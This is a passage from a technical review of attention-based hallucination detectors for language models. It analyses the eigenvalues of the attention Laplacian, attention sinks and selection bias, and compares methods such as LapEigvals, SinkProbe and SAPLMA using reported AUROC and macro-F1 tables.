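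The published results don't show which of the two explanations is right. Binkowski and colleagues found that 80% of heads passed their significance test for log self-attention, but the test was two-sided, so a head could pass by shifting in either direction. The test was also so sensitive that, with 4,000 answers of each kind, a head with an AUROC of 0.513 would pass. Counting how many heads shift in each direction, and measuring by how much, would distinguish between the explanations.

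### The 2026 rerun

A 2026 study by an overlapping team changes the size of the effect. On the same dataset and model, Binkowski and colleagues report 0.678 for AttentionScore and 0.827 for AttnLogDet. The rise in AttentionScore is general. Its 28 results in the new study run from 0.637 to 0.773, and even the lowest is above the highest of 2025, which was 0.594. The two studies share 15 combinations of model and dataset:

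| | AttentionScore | AttnLogDet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B, 2025 | 0.532 | 0.842 | 0.310 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B, 2026 | 0.678 | 0.827 | 0.149 |
| Average of 15 shared combinations, 2025 | 0.550 | 0.789 | 0.239 |
| Average of 15 shared combinations, 2026 | 0.692 | 0.785 | 0.093 |

Binkowski and colleagues don't explain the change. A reversed direction can't be the cause, since reversing a score of 0.532 gives 0.468. The new answers were sampled at temperature 0.1 instead of 1.0, the prompts are different, and gpt-4.1 replaced gpt-4o-mini as the judge. Any change that simply made hallucinations easier to recognise, or the labels more accurate, should also have helped the trained probe, but AttnLogDet's average hardly moved.

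That suggests a difference in the formula. The 2026 paper defines AttentionScore as an average over tokens and heads. The 2025 paper describes it as log-determinants summed over heads, and each log-determinant is a sum over tokens that is not divided by the number of tokens. If the 2025 code followed that description, the score depended heavily on text length. For example, if every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, going from 200 to 220 tokens changes the sum from −863 to −970, or 12%, but the average only from −4.32 to −4.41, or 2%. In the summed version, differences in length could easily hide a weak signal. A probe with one weight per head is less affected because length shifts the values for all heads in the same direction, and weights of opposite sign can cancel that shift.

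This is an inference from the two descriptions, and the new prompts could also have contributed. Computing both versions of the score on the same attention maps would test it in minutes. Until then, the benefit of supervision on these 15 combinations is best given as a range of about 0.09 to 0.24. The 2026 result also limits the first explanation for the weak sum, because an equal-weight average could not reach 0.69 if the heads' shifts cancelled completely.

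### The best of 128 useless scores

Choosing a layer uses labels even if the researcher fits nothing afterwards. Take a model with 32 layers and compute four statistics at each, which gives 128 scores. Suppose none of them has any connection to hallucination. With *m* hallucinated and *n* correct answers, the AUROC of a useless score averages 0.5 and has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}$$

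For 50 answers of each kind, this standard deviation is 0.058. The largest of 128 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of the 128 scores should have an AUROC of about 0.5 + 2.6 × 0.058 = 0.65. If the researcher also chooses each score's direction after seeing the labels, the expected best AUROC is 0.66.

| Independent scores tried | 100 answers, fixed direction | 100 answers, chosen direction | 1,000 answers, chosen direction |
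|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 128 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

All these figures assume equal numbers of hallucinated and correct answers. With 20 hallucinated and 80 correct answers, the best of 128 would average 0.69 even with the direction fixed.

Neighbouring layers give similar values, and some of the statistics are strongly correlated. In Noël's data, HFER and spectral entropy at layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B have a correlation of −0.975. The 128 scores therefore behave like a smaller number of independent ones, perhaps closer to the number in the middle row of the table.

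Luck of this size can't explain the proof results, because for Llama-3.1-8B, 156 of the 160 combinations of statistic and layer still differed significantly between valid and invalid proofs after a correction for multiple tests. Selection is a more serious problem when an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.7 comes from about 100 answers, because it could account for most of the apparent signal.

Selection also inflates results when the signal is real. In one experiment, Noël chose the threshold on a validation set of about 91 proofs and measured the final accuracy on another 91. Accuracy was lower on the second set for all seven models, falling from 84.1% to 79.6% on average.

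### A fair procedure

A fair test keeps the answers used for choosing apart from those used for reporting:

1. Divide the labelled answers by question, so that no question appears in both parts.
2. Use only the first part to choose the direction, layer, statistic and threshold, along with settings such as the number of eigenvalues.
3. Apply the finished detector to the second part once.
4. Report the result with the number of labelled answers used for choosing and the number of alternatives tried.

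When labels are scarce, nested cross-validation can replace the single split if every choice is repeated inside each round. The 2026 study by Binkowski and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation but reported the best of nine values of *k*, so the choice of *k* still depended on the test answers.

Shuffling the labels directly estimates how high an AUROC the search can reach by luck. Several hundred times, the researcher assigns the labels to the answers at random, repeats the whole search, and records the best AUROC. Unlike the calculation above, this accounts for the similarity between layers. If the real result isn't clearly higher than the shuffled ones, the search could have produced it by luck.

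The number of labels a detector needs depends on how they are used. If 25 hallucinated and 25 correct answers are used to determine whether high or low scores indicate hallucination, the result would be wrong about 3% of the time for a score with a true AUROC of 0.65, and about 27% of the time for one with a true AUROC of 0.55. Setting a threshold takes more labels. If a threshold flags 2 of 50 correct answers, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, which is too wide a range for a system that has to limit false alarms.

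Detectors should also be compared using the same number of labels. Someone with 100 labelled answers could calibrate one spectral score, fit a small probe to a few such scores, or fit a strongly penalised probe to all the heads. The published comparisons don't show which option would work best with 100 labels, because they mostly compare a score that uses no labels, or a few dozen, with probes trained on hundreds or thousands.

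## What the eigenvalues measure

Each eigenvalue of the directed attention Laplacian is the average attention a token receives minus its self-attention weight. Neither quantity depends on how the rest of the graph is connected, although Binkowski and colleagues built LapEigvals on the idea that hallucinations might accompany bottlenecks in the flow of information. In their 2026 paper, they noted that researchers studying attention sinks already had a name for this average.

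### Attention sinks and the sink score

An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention from later tokens although it carries little meaning. Binkowski and colleagues found that the most frequent top sinks in three models were mostly special tokens, spaces, punctuation and answer-format markers, in both hallucinated and correct answers.

Heavy attention to such a token need not have much effect. A head's output for token *u* is a weighted sum of value vectors, which carry the information that tokens pass on:

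$$o_u = \sum_{i \le u} a_{ui}\, v_i$$

A token with weight 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a token with weight 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2. Earlier studies that Binkowski and colleagues cite found that typical sinks, such as the start token, have short value vectors. One proposed explanation is that sinks keep tokens from mixing too much by letting a head give them most of its weight while changing the hidden states very little.

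The sink score of token *i* is the average weight it receives from the tokens that can attend to it:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{T} a_{ui}, \qquad \lambda_i = s_i - a_{ii}$$

The equation on the right is the identity from the 2026 paper. It holds exactly because the directed Laplacian is triangular.

The average includes the token's self-attention weight. This hardly matters for an early token in a long text, since that weight is one entry among hundreds. But the last token has no later tokens, so its sink score is just its self-attention weight. A final token with a self-attention weight of 0.3 therefore gets a sink score of 0.3, even though no other token attends to it. Subtracting the self-attention weight corrects this.

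### The first token drops out

The same subtraction has a stranger effect at the start of the text, where a self-attention weight of 1 keeps the first token's eigenvalue from ever being positive. If later tokens give the first token an average weight of $m_1$, its eigenvalue is

$$\lambda_1 = s_1 - 1 = -\frac{T-1}{T}\,(1 - m_1)$$

In a text of 200 tokens, if the later tokens give the first token an average attention weight of 0.6, its sink score is 0.602 and its eigenvalue is −0.398. With an average weight of 0.9, the score is 0.90 and the eigenvalue is −0.10. Even a sink this strong has a negative eigenvalue, and LapEigvals keeps only the largest eigenvalues.

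The first token's eigenvalue is never higher than the average of the others. Each later token's attention weights sum to 1, so its self-attention weight is at most 1 minus the weight it gives the first token. Averaged over the later tokens, self-attention is therefore at most $1 - m_1$. Each later token's eigenvalue is at least the negative of its self-attention weight, so the average of these eigenvalues is at least $\lambda_1$. The strongest sink's eigenvalue is therefore usually outside the top *k*. It can still be included when the text is barely longer than *k* tokens, or when a few very large eigenvalues pull up the average.

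A probe on LapEigvals can still detect a strong sink at the first token indirectly, from how close the other eigenvalues are to 0. If every later token gives the first token at least 0.9 of its attention, at most 0.1 is left for all other tokens, so every other eigenvalue must lie between −0.1 and 0.1. If they give it at least 0.5, the range is −0.5 to 0.5.

The top of the list can hold only a limited number of other sinks. In the 200-token text where the first token receives 0.6 on average, about 80 units of attention remain for the other tokens. Each token in the first half has at least 100 tokens after it, so if they give it more than 0.05 on average, it uses more than 5 of those units. At most 15 tokens in that half can receive that much. The remaining tokens in that half each have an eigenvalue of at most 0.05 minus their self-attention weight, so their order depends mainly on how little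 attention they give themselves. With *k* = 100, many of the features are likely to reflect low self-attention more than strong sinks.

### SinkProbe

SinkProbe, the detector in the 2026 paper, omits the subtraction. For each head, Binkowski and colleagues sort the sink scores and keep the *k* largest, then join these across heads and layers. They fit logistic regression, this time without PCA, so that each weight corresponds to a specific head and rank. Each head's list now includes the first token's score, usually at the top.

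SinkProbe uses only the attention each token receives, which provides half of the test missing from the 2025 study. It outscored LapEigvals on most combinations of model and dataset, so the Laplacian's subtraction is not what makes these features work. A probe given received attention and self-attention as separate inputs is still needed to tell whether self-attention adds anything.

The highest-ranked sink was almost always in the prompt, as expected of a start token. From the third rank on, sinks were increasingly likely to be in the answer, especially on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Binkowski and colleagues conclude that these later sinks are crucial for detection, because accuracy rose markedly as *k* went from 2 to 5. This is reasonable, but the ranking favours the end of the text for two reasons. GSM8K answers contain worked steps and so make up more of the text, and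 a token near the end can get a high sink score from its own weight and one or two neighbours. Some of the "sinks" in answers may therefore not be sinks in the usual sense.

#### The sparse probe

To find out which scores matter, Binkowski and colleagues refitted the probe with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets most of them to exactly 0. They used the ten largest sink scores per head. The probe kept between about 1% and 4% of the features:

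| Dataset | Answers, Llama-3.2-3B | Kept of 6,720 | Answers, Mistral-Nemo | Kept of 12,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 763 | 58 | 813 | 110 |
| GSM8K | 1,302 | 38 | 1,211 | 82 |
| NQ-Open | 2,722 | 204 | 3,603 | 510 |
| UMWP (maths word problems) | 5,195 | 228 | 5,194 | 177 |

They take this as evidence of a relatively localised signature, but the counts don't establish that. When several heads carry the same information, this penalty tends to keep one and discard the others, so a signal spread over hundreds of heads can appear confined to a few dozen. Their check with SHAP, another measure of feature importance, spread the importance over more features, although the two methods' top-ranked features largely overlapped. The number of features kept also depends on the amount of data. The software adds up the errors over all answers but counts the penalty once, so a fixed penalty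 weighs more heavily on a small dataset. For both models, the two smaller datasets have the lowest counts.

The middle and final layers had the largest total weights. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a weight's size depends on the scale of its feature, and the paper doesn't mention rescaling the features.

A more serious gap is that Binkowski and colleagues don't report how many weights are positive or negative, only how many are non-zero and how large they are in each layer. So the analysis doesn't show whether hallucinated answers come with stronger or weaker sinks. They need that information to support their interpretation that hallucination marks a shift from attention grounded in the input to "compressed, prior-dominated computation".

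#### Large value vectors

According to the paper's abstract, the probe relies mainly on sinks with large value vectors. This would make sense, since those are the sinks that can change a head's output. The evidence comes from Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K and NQ-Open, where Binkowski and colleagues looked at the tokens important to the probe and compared the length of the attention output between hallucinated and correct answers in each layer. In the middle layers, the difference peaked where the probe's weights were largest, but in some other layers the two did not match.

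However, they measured the length of the output $o_u$, which can change while every value vector stays the same. For example, if two value vectors of length 1 are at right angles, equal weights give an output of length 0.71, while putting all the weight on one of them gives a length of 1. So more concentrated attention can lengthen the output by itself. Comparing the value vectors of the selected sinks directly would separate the two explanations, but the link would still be only a correlation.

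#### Other detectors

They also argue that sinks underlie several other attention-based detectors, but only LapEigvals is related to sinks by an exact identity. For AttentionScore, they argue that attention going to sinks leaves less for the diagonal. That is true, but a token with a self-attention weight of 0.1 contributes the same amount whether the other 0.9 goes to one sink or is spread over 50 tokens. They acknowledge that Lookback Lens has no algebraic relation to sinks, only a coupling through the fixed row sums. The last detector, TOHA, treats strong attention as a short distance and connects the answer's tokens to the prompt by the shortest possible tree. Sinks are likely to appear in this tree, but its total length also depends on other edges.

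### Directed eigenvalues don't depend on wiring

The two four-token maps compared earlier had identical directed eigenvalues but Fiedler values of 0.5 and 0.339. In the second map, token 3 moves 0.3 of its attention from token 2 to token 1, and token 4 does the opposite, so the column sums are the same in both maps.

Any such exchange between two later tokens and two earlier ones leaves every directed eigenvalue unchanged, as long as no weight becomes negative or 0. Many such exchanges are possible, because a map of 200 tokens has 19,900 weights that can vary freely once the row sums are fixed, but at most 199 nonzero directed eigenvalues.

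With other numbers, an exchange can create or remove an almost complete split in the graph. Let two maps share the rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.01, 0.99, 0, 0), and differ in the rest:

| | Split map | Mixed map |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 3** | 0.79, 0.01, 0.2, 0 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.2, 0 |
| **Row 4** | 0.01, 0.78, 0.01, 0.2 | 0.40, 0.39, 0.01, 0.2 |
| **Directed eigenvalues** | −0.548, −0.397, −0.095, 0 | −0.548, −0.397, −0.095, 0 |
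| **Fiedler value** | 0.02 | 0.405 |

In the split map, tokens 1 and 3 have almost no connection to tokens 2 and 4. Despite this clear bottleneck, LapEigvals would compute identical features from both maps.

### What remains of the bottleneck explanation

A bottleneck in the attention graph doesn't by itself change the eigenvalues of the directed Laplacian, so the accuracy of LapEigvals isn't evidence that bottlenecks accompany hallucinations. They may still do so, and they may also change how much attention tokens receive, in which case LapEigvals would respond to them indirectly.

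The eigenvalues are also a poor match for the theory of over-squashing in language models, which concerns how much an early token can influence the last one. In a single head, that influence depends on the weight the last token gives the early token. In the first four-token example, the exchange cut the last token's weight on token 1 from 0.4 to 0.1, but no eigenvalue changed.

The symmetrised Laplacian does respond to bottlenecks, but sinks make its Fiedler value harder to interpret. Suppose every later token attends to the first token with weight *c* and to itself with the remaining weight. The symmetrised graph is then a star with edges of weight *c*/2, and its Fiedler value is *c*/2 for any text of three or more tokens. Adding other edges cannot lower it. So if every later token attends to the first with a weight of at least 0.8, the Fiedler value is at least 0.4, and for long texts it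 cannot be much above 0.5 in any head. In heads with such a strong sink, the Fiedler value therefore measures little more than the sink's strength.

An undirected star has no bottleneck, since any two tokens connect through the centre. In a decoder, that connection doesn't carry information, because the first token attends only to itself and so can't pass anything from token 2 to token 3. A high Fiedler value may therefore come from a head that moves almost no information between tokens, and a fall in the value may only mean that the sink has weakened. Removing the start token and rescaling the rows, as Bao and colleagues do in their work on number sequences, would make the Fiedler value a better test of the bottleneck explanation, although other sinks would remain.

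Dahlem and colleagues used their graph of queries and keys to test how much of the signal comes from which tokens attend to which. They compared real attention maps with randomised ones that preserved how much attention each token received. Measured relative to these random maps, conductance (the quantity *h* in Cheeger's inequality) separated hallucinated from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.57. Most of its signal therefore came from how much attention each token received, the same kind of information that sink scores contain. The second singular value of the normalised map kept an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80, which suggests that which tokens attend to which also matters.

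If that holds up, the symmetrised methods can use a signal that LapEigvals cannot contain. But the contrast is puzzling, because conductance and the second singular value had a correlation of −0.99 across answers in Pythia-160M, one of the small models in the study. This suggests that either both or neither should survive the control. The conductance values are also estimates, because computing the exact minimum is infeasible for large graphs.

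A general bottleneck theory also has trouble explaining the direction of the effect, which differs between datasets. In Pythia-160M, hallucinated answers had lower conductance than correct ones on HaluEval, with a standardised difference of −2.6, which fits a bottleneck. On MedHallu, a medical dataset, they had slightly higher conductance (+0.3). Answer length is closely tied to the labels on HaluEval, so the larger difference may partly reflect length. Dahlem and colleagues propose that attention can fail by being too concentrated to reach the relevant text, or so diffuse that it dilutes that text. This accounts for both results, but the theory needs a way to predict which direction a new dataset will show.

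Bottlenecks are also common in ordinary attention. Dahlem and colleagues proved that if every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, any cut of the text into an earlier and a later part has a conductance of at least 1/5. But 18% to 19% of heads fall below this bound in GPT-2, 45% to 63% in Pythia-160M and 80% to 82% in the decoder of Flan-T5. These figures pool hallucinated and correct answers. A low value in one head therefore doesn't by itself indicate an error, and a detector has to compare values with what is normal for that model.

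### The orientation theorem

The star example depends on the direction of attention, which symmetrised methods discard. The theorem by Dahlem and colleagues mentioned earlier establishes this limit. Their normalised map *M* divides each attention weight by the square root of its column sum. A score computed only from the singular values of *M*, or only from the eigenvalues of its symmetric part $\tfrac12(M + M^{\top})$, is the same for *M* and its transpose, so it can't show which way information flows.

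The proof is short. A matrix *M* and its transpose $M^{\top}$ have the same singular values, and swapping them leaves the average of the two unchanged. Dahlem and colleagues describe the algebra as classical and present their contribution as showing what a detector loses as a result.

They add a bound for scores that do respond to direction. Suppose a score changes by at most *L* times the size of any change in the matrix, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries. Then

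$$|F(M) - F(M^{\top})| \le 2L\,\lVert M_{\text{asym}} \rVert_F, \qquad M_{\text{asym}} = \tfrac12(M - M^{\top})$$

and some scores reach the bound. The asymmetry coefficient *G* divides the size of $M_{\text{asym}}$ by the size of *M*. It measures how asymmetric the map is, but reversing the edges doesn't change it either. To recover the direction, a score has to keep the signs of the entries in $M_{\text{asym}}$.

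In a decoder, the mask already fixes the direction of every edge, but a token's degree in the symmetrised graph combines the attention it gives with the attention it receives. Leaving self-attention aside, a token gives others at most 1 in total, which adds at most 0.5 to its degree, so anything above 0.5 must come from attention received. Symmetrising therefore doesn't confuse strong sinks with tokens that give attention, but it can confuse the two kinds of token when their degrees are small, as in the three-token examples given earlier.

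#### Does it apply to LapEigvals?

The theorem applies in full to Noël's Fiedler value and to Free-Energy Signatures. Dahlem and colleagues also list LapEigvals, which they describe as using a symmetrised graph, but that is true only of the adaptation by Deng and colleagues. The original by Binkowski and colleagues takes its degrees from column sums, and transposing the map turns its rows into columns. Every column of the reversed map sums to 1, and column *i* has *i* non-zero entries, so the eigenvalues become

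$$\lambda_i^{\text{rev}} = \frac{1}{i} - a_{ii}$$

The formula no longer includes the attention each token receives. In the 200-token text whose first token receives an average attention of 0.6, that token's eigenvalue changes from −0.398 to 0. The original features therefore depend on direction, so the theorem doesn't cover them. It still covers AttnEigvals and AttentionScore, because transposing a map doesn't change its diagonal.

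The classification is understandable in one sense, because any square matrix has the same eigenvalues as its transpose, so transposing the finished Laplacian $D - A$ leaves them unchanged. The eigenvalues can change only if one reverses the attention before computing the degrees, which is what reversing the flow of information would mean here. The May 2026 version of the paper by Dahlem and colleagues also describes LapEigvals as using $D - A$ built from raw attention matrices, which is closer to the published method than the symmetrised description.

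LapEigvals sorts the eigenvalues and discards the tokens' positions. A large eigenvalue therefore shows that some token receives much more attention than it gives itself, but not where that attention came from or whether the token is in the question, a supplied document or the answer. Detecting whether an answer drew on the supplied text requires this information, which Lookback Lens keeps by averaging attention over the context and the answer separately.

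## Accuracy against raw attention and hidden-state features

When tested on the same answers, LapEigvals performs about as well as other good probes on attention maps and slightly worse than a probe on hidden states. These comparisons can't be made with accuracy figures from separate studies, because detection is much easier on some sets of answers than on others, even when they come from the same model and dataset.

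### Attention features on the same answers

Binkowski and colleagues (2026) compared SinkProbe with six other attention-based detectors on four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, using five question-answering datasets and two sets of mathematics problems. Every detector except AttentionScore, which needs no training, was a logistic regression evaluated by five-fold cross-validation. MTopDiv is the tree length that TOHA computes.

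The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four models. The TriviaQA column and the overall average leave out TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Detector | GSM8K | HaluEval | NQ-Open | SQuADv2 | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | UMWP | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SinkProbe | 0.834 | 0.858 | 0.789 | 0.780 | 0.863 | 0.786 | 0.852 | 0.822 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.834 | 0.845 | 0.779 | 0.773 | 0.842 | 0.771 | 0.833 | 0.810 |
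| MTopDiv | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.780 | 0.775 | 0.853 | 0.785 | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| LapEigvals | 0.808 | 0.842 | 0.777 | 0.771 | 0.848 | 0.767 | 0.816 | 0.802 |
| AttnLogDet | 0.803 | 0.817 | 0.758 | 0.750 | 0.812 | 0.777 | 0.836 | 0.793 |
| AttnEigvals | 0.793 | 0.815 | 0.750 | 0.749 | 0.815 | 0.772 | 0.803 | 0.784 |
| AttentionScore | 0.737 | 0.727 | 0.683 | 0.653 | 0.679 | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.701 |

SinkProbe scored highest in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, and it beat LapEigvals in 26. On this evidence, subtracting the self-attention weights lowers the AUROC of LapEigvals by about 0.02. LapEigvals came first only once, on GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, by 0.826 to 0.824.

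LapEigvals still usually beats the probes that use self-attention weights alone. It scored higher than AttnEigvals in 23 combinations and higher than AttnLogDet in 21, with one tie. But its average lead over AttnLogDet is only 0.010, compared with 0.034 in the original study. AttnLogDet uses one number per head, so the extra eigenvalues in LapEigvals improve accuracy only slightly relative to how many there are.

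Lookback Lens also uses one number per head, and it beat LapEigvals in 17 combinations and tied in one. Separating the prompt from the answer may help it, but that can't be the whole explanation, because SinkProbe doesn't separate them and scores higher than both methods. The comparison slightly favours LapEigvals, since Binkowski and colleagues reported its best result over nine values of *k*, while Lookback Lens has no *k* to choose.

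#### How large the gaps are

Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between folds. In at least 15 of SinkProbe's 23 wins, its lead over the runner-up is smaller than the standard deviation of its own score across the five folds. On NQ-Open with Phi-3.5, for example, SinkProbe scored 0.821 and LapEigvals 0.820, with standard deviations of 0.011 and 0.020.

That comparison is rough and probably too strict, because some folds contain harder answers, which lower every detector's score. SinkProbe could lead by 0.005 in all five folds even if both scores varied by 0.02 between folds. The standard deviation of the fold-by-fold differences would show whether the lead is consistent, but the paper gives only the standard deviation of each score. SinkProbe's wins in 26 of 28 comparisons are better evidence that it beats LapEigvals than any single gap, although the comparisons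 aren't independent, because the models answered the same questions.

A few gaps are too large to dismiss. On the word problems in UMWP, SinkProbe reached 0.879 with Llama-3.1-8B and LapEigvals 0.834, with standard deviations of 0.009 and 0.016. With Llama-3.2-3B on the same dataset, AttnLogDet won easily:

| Detector | AUROC on UMWP, Llama-3.2-3B | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLogDet | 0.809 | 0.017 |
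| SinkProbe | 0.757 | 0.017 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.749 | 0.020 |
| MTopDiv | 0.735 | 0.017 |
| LapEigvals | 0.720 | 0.010 |
| AttnEigvals | 0.704 | 0.025 |
| AttentionScore | 0.702 | 0.017 |

The gap between AttnLogDet and AttnEigvals is the strangest result because both use self-attention weights, though AttnEigvals keeps only the largest ones, while very small weights strongly affect AttnLogDet's average logarithm. Those small weights, or the average over the whole text, may have separated right from wrong answers for this model. The other three models don't show the same pattern, with gaps of 0.021 or less, so it may be peculiar to one set of answers. Without this combination, LapEigvals would lead AttnLogDet by 0.013 on average.

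LapEigvals has the lowest average of the six trained probes only on TruthfulQA, the smallest dataset. Its standard deviations there range from 0.042 to 0.068, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little.

#### A second research group

Viganò and colleagues repeated part of the original LapEigvals experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, using a DeepSeek model as the judge. They also trained a probe on the 16 largest eigenvalues of their token-difference operator, which measures how much variation between tokens remains after an attention head averages them.

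| Dataset | AttnEigvals | AttnLogDet | LapEigvals | Token-difference eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.800 | 0.778 | 0.852 | 0.824 |
| GSM8K | 0.860 | 0.859 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| TriviaQA | 0.839 | 0.835 | 0.892 | 0.873 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.800 | 0.836 | 0.810 | 0.845 |

In tests by a different team using a different judge, LapEigvals beat AttnEigvals by about 0.05 on CoQA and TriviaQA, much as in the original study. The lead was 0.01 or less on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and AttnLogDet beat both methods on TruthfulQA.

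The token-difference eigenvalues average 0.852 and LapEigvals 0.855, so neither has a real advantage in accuracy. LapEigvals takes much less compute because the token-difference operator is a dense matrix. For that reason, Viganò and colleagues used only 16 eigenvalues per head, and the first is always 1, so it gives the probe no information. They don't claim that their features are always better, and they expect that a richer set of Laplacian features could match or outperform them.

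A neural network could learn features from an attention graph instead of relying on eigenvalues. Binkowski and colleagues cite one such detector, by Frasca and colleagues (2026), which passes messages along the edges of attention graphs, but they didn't include it in their comparison. Their results therefore don't show whether learned graph features would beat SinkProbe or LapEigvals.

### Hidden states on the same answers

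A probe on hidden states is easier to build than LapEigvals. It is usually a classifier fitted to the last token's hidden state at one layer, which is about 4,000 numbers for a model with 8 billion parameters. SAPLMA, a 2023 detector by Azaria and Mitchell, uses a small neural network as the classifier.

Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, ran SAPLMA, Lookback Lens and LapEigvals on the same answers from four models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The models answered questions from TriviaQA, MMLU, NQ-Open and HaluEval without a supporting passage. For LapEigvals, Mi and colleagues used the 10 largest eigenvalues per head, where the original usually did best with 100, and replaced logistic regression with a small neural network. They still reduced the features to 512 with PCA. For SAPLMA, they chose among eight layers using validation answers separate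 from the test set.

The main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the hallucinated and correct classes, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It depends on a threshold, so these figures can't be compared with AUROC. Accuracy would be misleading because the classes are so uneven. About 86% of Llama-3.1-70B's TriviaQA answers were correct, so a rule that labels every answer correct would be 86% accurate. That is better than the 83% of both SAPLMA and LapEigvals, but the rule's macro-F1 would be only about 46%.

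| Model | Detector | TriviaQA | MMLU | NQ-Open | HaluEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SAPLMA | 77.1 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 75.7 | 73.9 |
| | LapEigvals | 74.9 | 68.8 | 69.6 | 75.8 | 72.3 |
| | Lookback Lens | 71.7 | 72.7 | 68.6 | 75.1 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | SAPLMA | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.6 | 77.2 | 72.8 |
| | LapEigvals | 72.3 | 68.6 | 66.0 | 76.2 | 70.8 |
| | Lookback Lens | 70.0 | 69.0 | 64.3 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
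| Qwen2.5-32B | SAPLMA | 76.7 | 69.4 | 76.8 | 76.7 | 74.9 |
| | LapEigvals | 74.6 | 64.2 | 76.3 | 76.4 | 72.9 |
| | Lookback Lens | 76.6 | 68.1 | 76.6 | 78.5 | 75.0 |
| Mistral-7B | SAPLMA | 76.7 | 70.9 | 73.0 | 74.9 | 73.9 |
| | LapEigvals | 74.2 | 68.3 | 73.6 | 73.4 | 72.4 |
| | Lookback Lens | 73.8 | 69.6 | 71.5 | 74.8 | 72.4 |

SAPLMA beat LapEigvals fairly consistently, in 13 of the 16 combinations, with an average accuracy of 73.9% against 72.1%. The gap is largest on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, at nearly 3 points, and is under 1 point on HaluEval. The result for any single combination is weak evidence. NQ-Open, for example, has only about 650 test answers, so an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

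The changes to LapEigvals probably don't explain the gap. Binkowski and colleagues found in 2026 that LapEigvals performed at or near its best on Llama-3.2-3B with fewer than 10 eigenvalues per head. The effect of replacing logistic regression is harder to judge, and SAPLMA may not be the best hidden-state probe, so tuning both methods carefully could widen or narrow the gap.

Using hidden states doesn't guarantee a better detector. Mi and colleagues also tested TSV, which adds a trained vector to the hidden states at one layer so that correct and hallucinated answers separate more clearly in later layers. TSV averaged 72.5%, barely above LapEigvals, and with Llama-3.1-8B it scored lower than LapEigvals (70.7% against 72.3%).

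#### Adding the model's own judgement

The purpose of the study was to improve such detectors with LaaB, a training method that uses the model's opinion of its own answer. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model whether its answer reflects the facts, and record "yes" or "no".
2. Train a second detector, on internal features from that judgement, to predict whether the judgement is right.
3. Convert its prediction into one about the answer. If the model said "yes", the answer is correct exactly when the judgement is. If it said "no", the answer is correct exactly when the judgement is wrong.
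4. While training both detectors, penalise them for disagreeing about the answer.

LaaB raised the macro-F1 of LapEigvals in all 16 combinations, to an average of 73.3%. It raised SAPLMA, which uses hidden states, to 75.1%, so SAPLMA's lead over LapEigvals stayed at 1.8 points. After training with LaaB, only the original detector has to run.

#### When the model has a document to work from

These results apply to questions the model answers from memory. When the facts were in a supplied document, Lookback Lens performed about as well as a hidden-state probe. *Detecting Contextual Hallucinations in Large Language Models with Frequency-Aware Attention* (2026) reports that an attention detector can outperform methods based on internal representations in that setting. The detector treats attention during generation as a signal and measures how rapidly it fluctuates, so "high frequency" refers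 to quick changes as the model writes, whereas Noël's HFER concerns differences between tokens that attend to each other.

#### A comparison without training

*MMD-Flagger* (Mitsuzawa and Garreau, 2025) used Laplacian eigenvalues and hidden states in a detector that compares sampled answers. Besides the answer under test, the model generates five more at each of ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. The detector converts every answer into a feature vector, then measures the maximum mean discrepancy between the tested answer and the samples at each temperature. In its simplest (linear) form, this distance depends on the gap between the average vectors.

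Mitsuzawa and Garreau expect this distance to grow steadily with temperature for a sound answer, and to dip and then rise for a hallucinated one. The score is the drop before the lowest point plus the rise after it. Their Laplacian features are the 10 or 100 largest eigenvalues per head, used without PCA or a trained classifier, and they describe the Laplacian as normalised. The table gives AUROC with the linear distance. The first three columns are for MUCH, a multilingual dataset.

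| Features | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B | Mistral-7B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian, 10 per head | 0.586 | 0.480 | 0.742 | – |
| Laplacian, 100 per head | 0.622 | 0.469 | 0.558 | 0.512 |
| Raw attention, 100 per head | 0.509 | 0.457 | 0.394 | 0.587 |
| Hidden state, last token | 0.555 | 0.473 | 0.362 | 0.495 |
| Hidden states, average | 0.508 | 0.567 | 0.408 | 0.521 |

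Laplacian features scored higher than hidden states for two of the three models on MUCH. But most of the scores are close to chance, and the ranking depends on the distance used. With a Gaussian version of the distance, the score for the ten-eigenvalue features rose to 0.620 for Llama-3.2-3B and fell to 0.471 for Gemma-3-4B.

On TriviaQA, EigenScore, which measures how widely the hidden states of sampled answers spread out, reached 0.794. The hidden states therefore contained far more information than the scoring rule based on the dip in distance captured. The table mainly shows which features suit that one rule, so it doesn't contradict the results of Mi and colleagues.

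### Hidden-state probes on supplied answers

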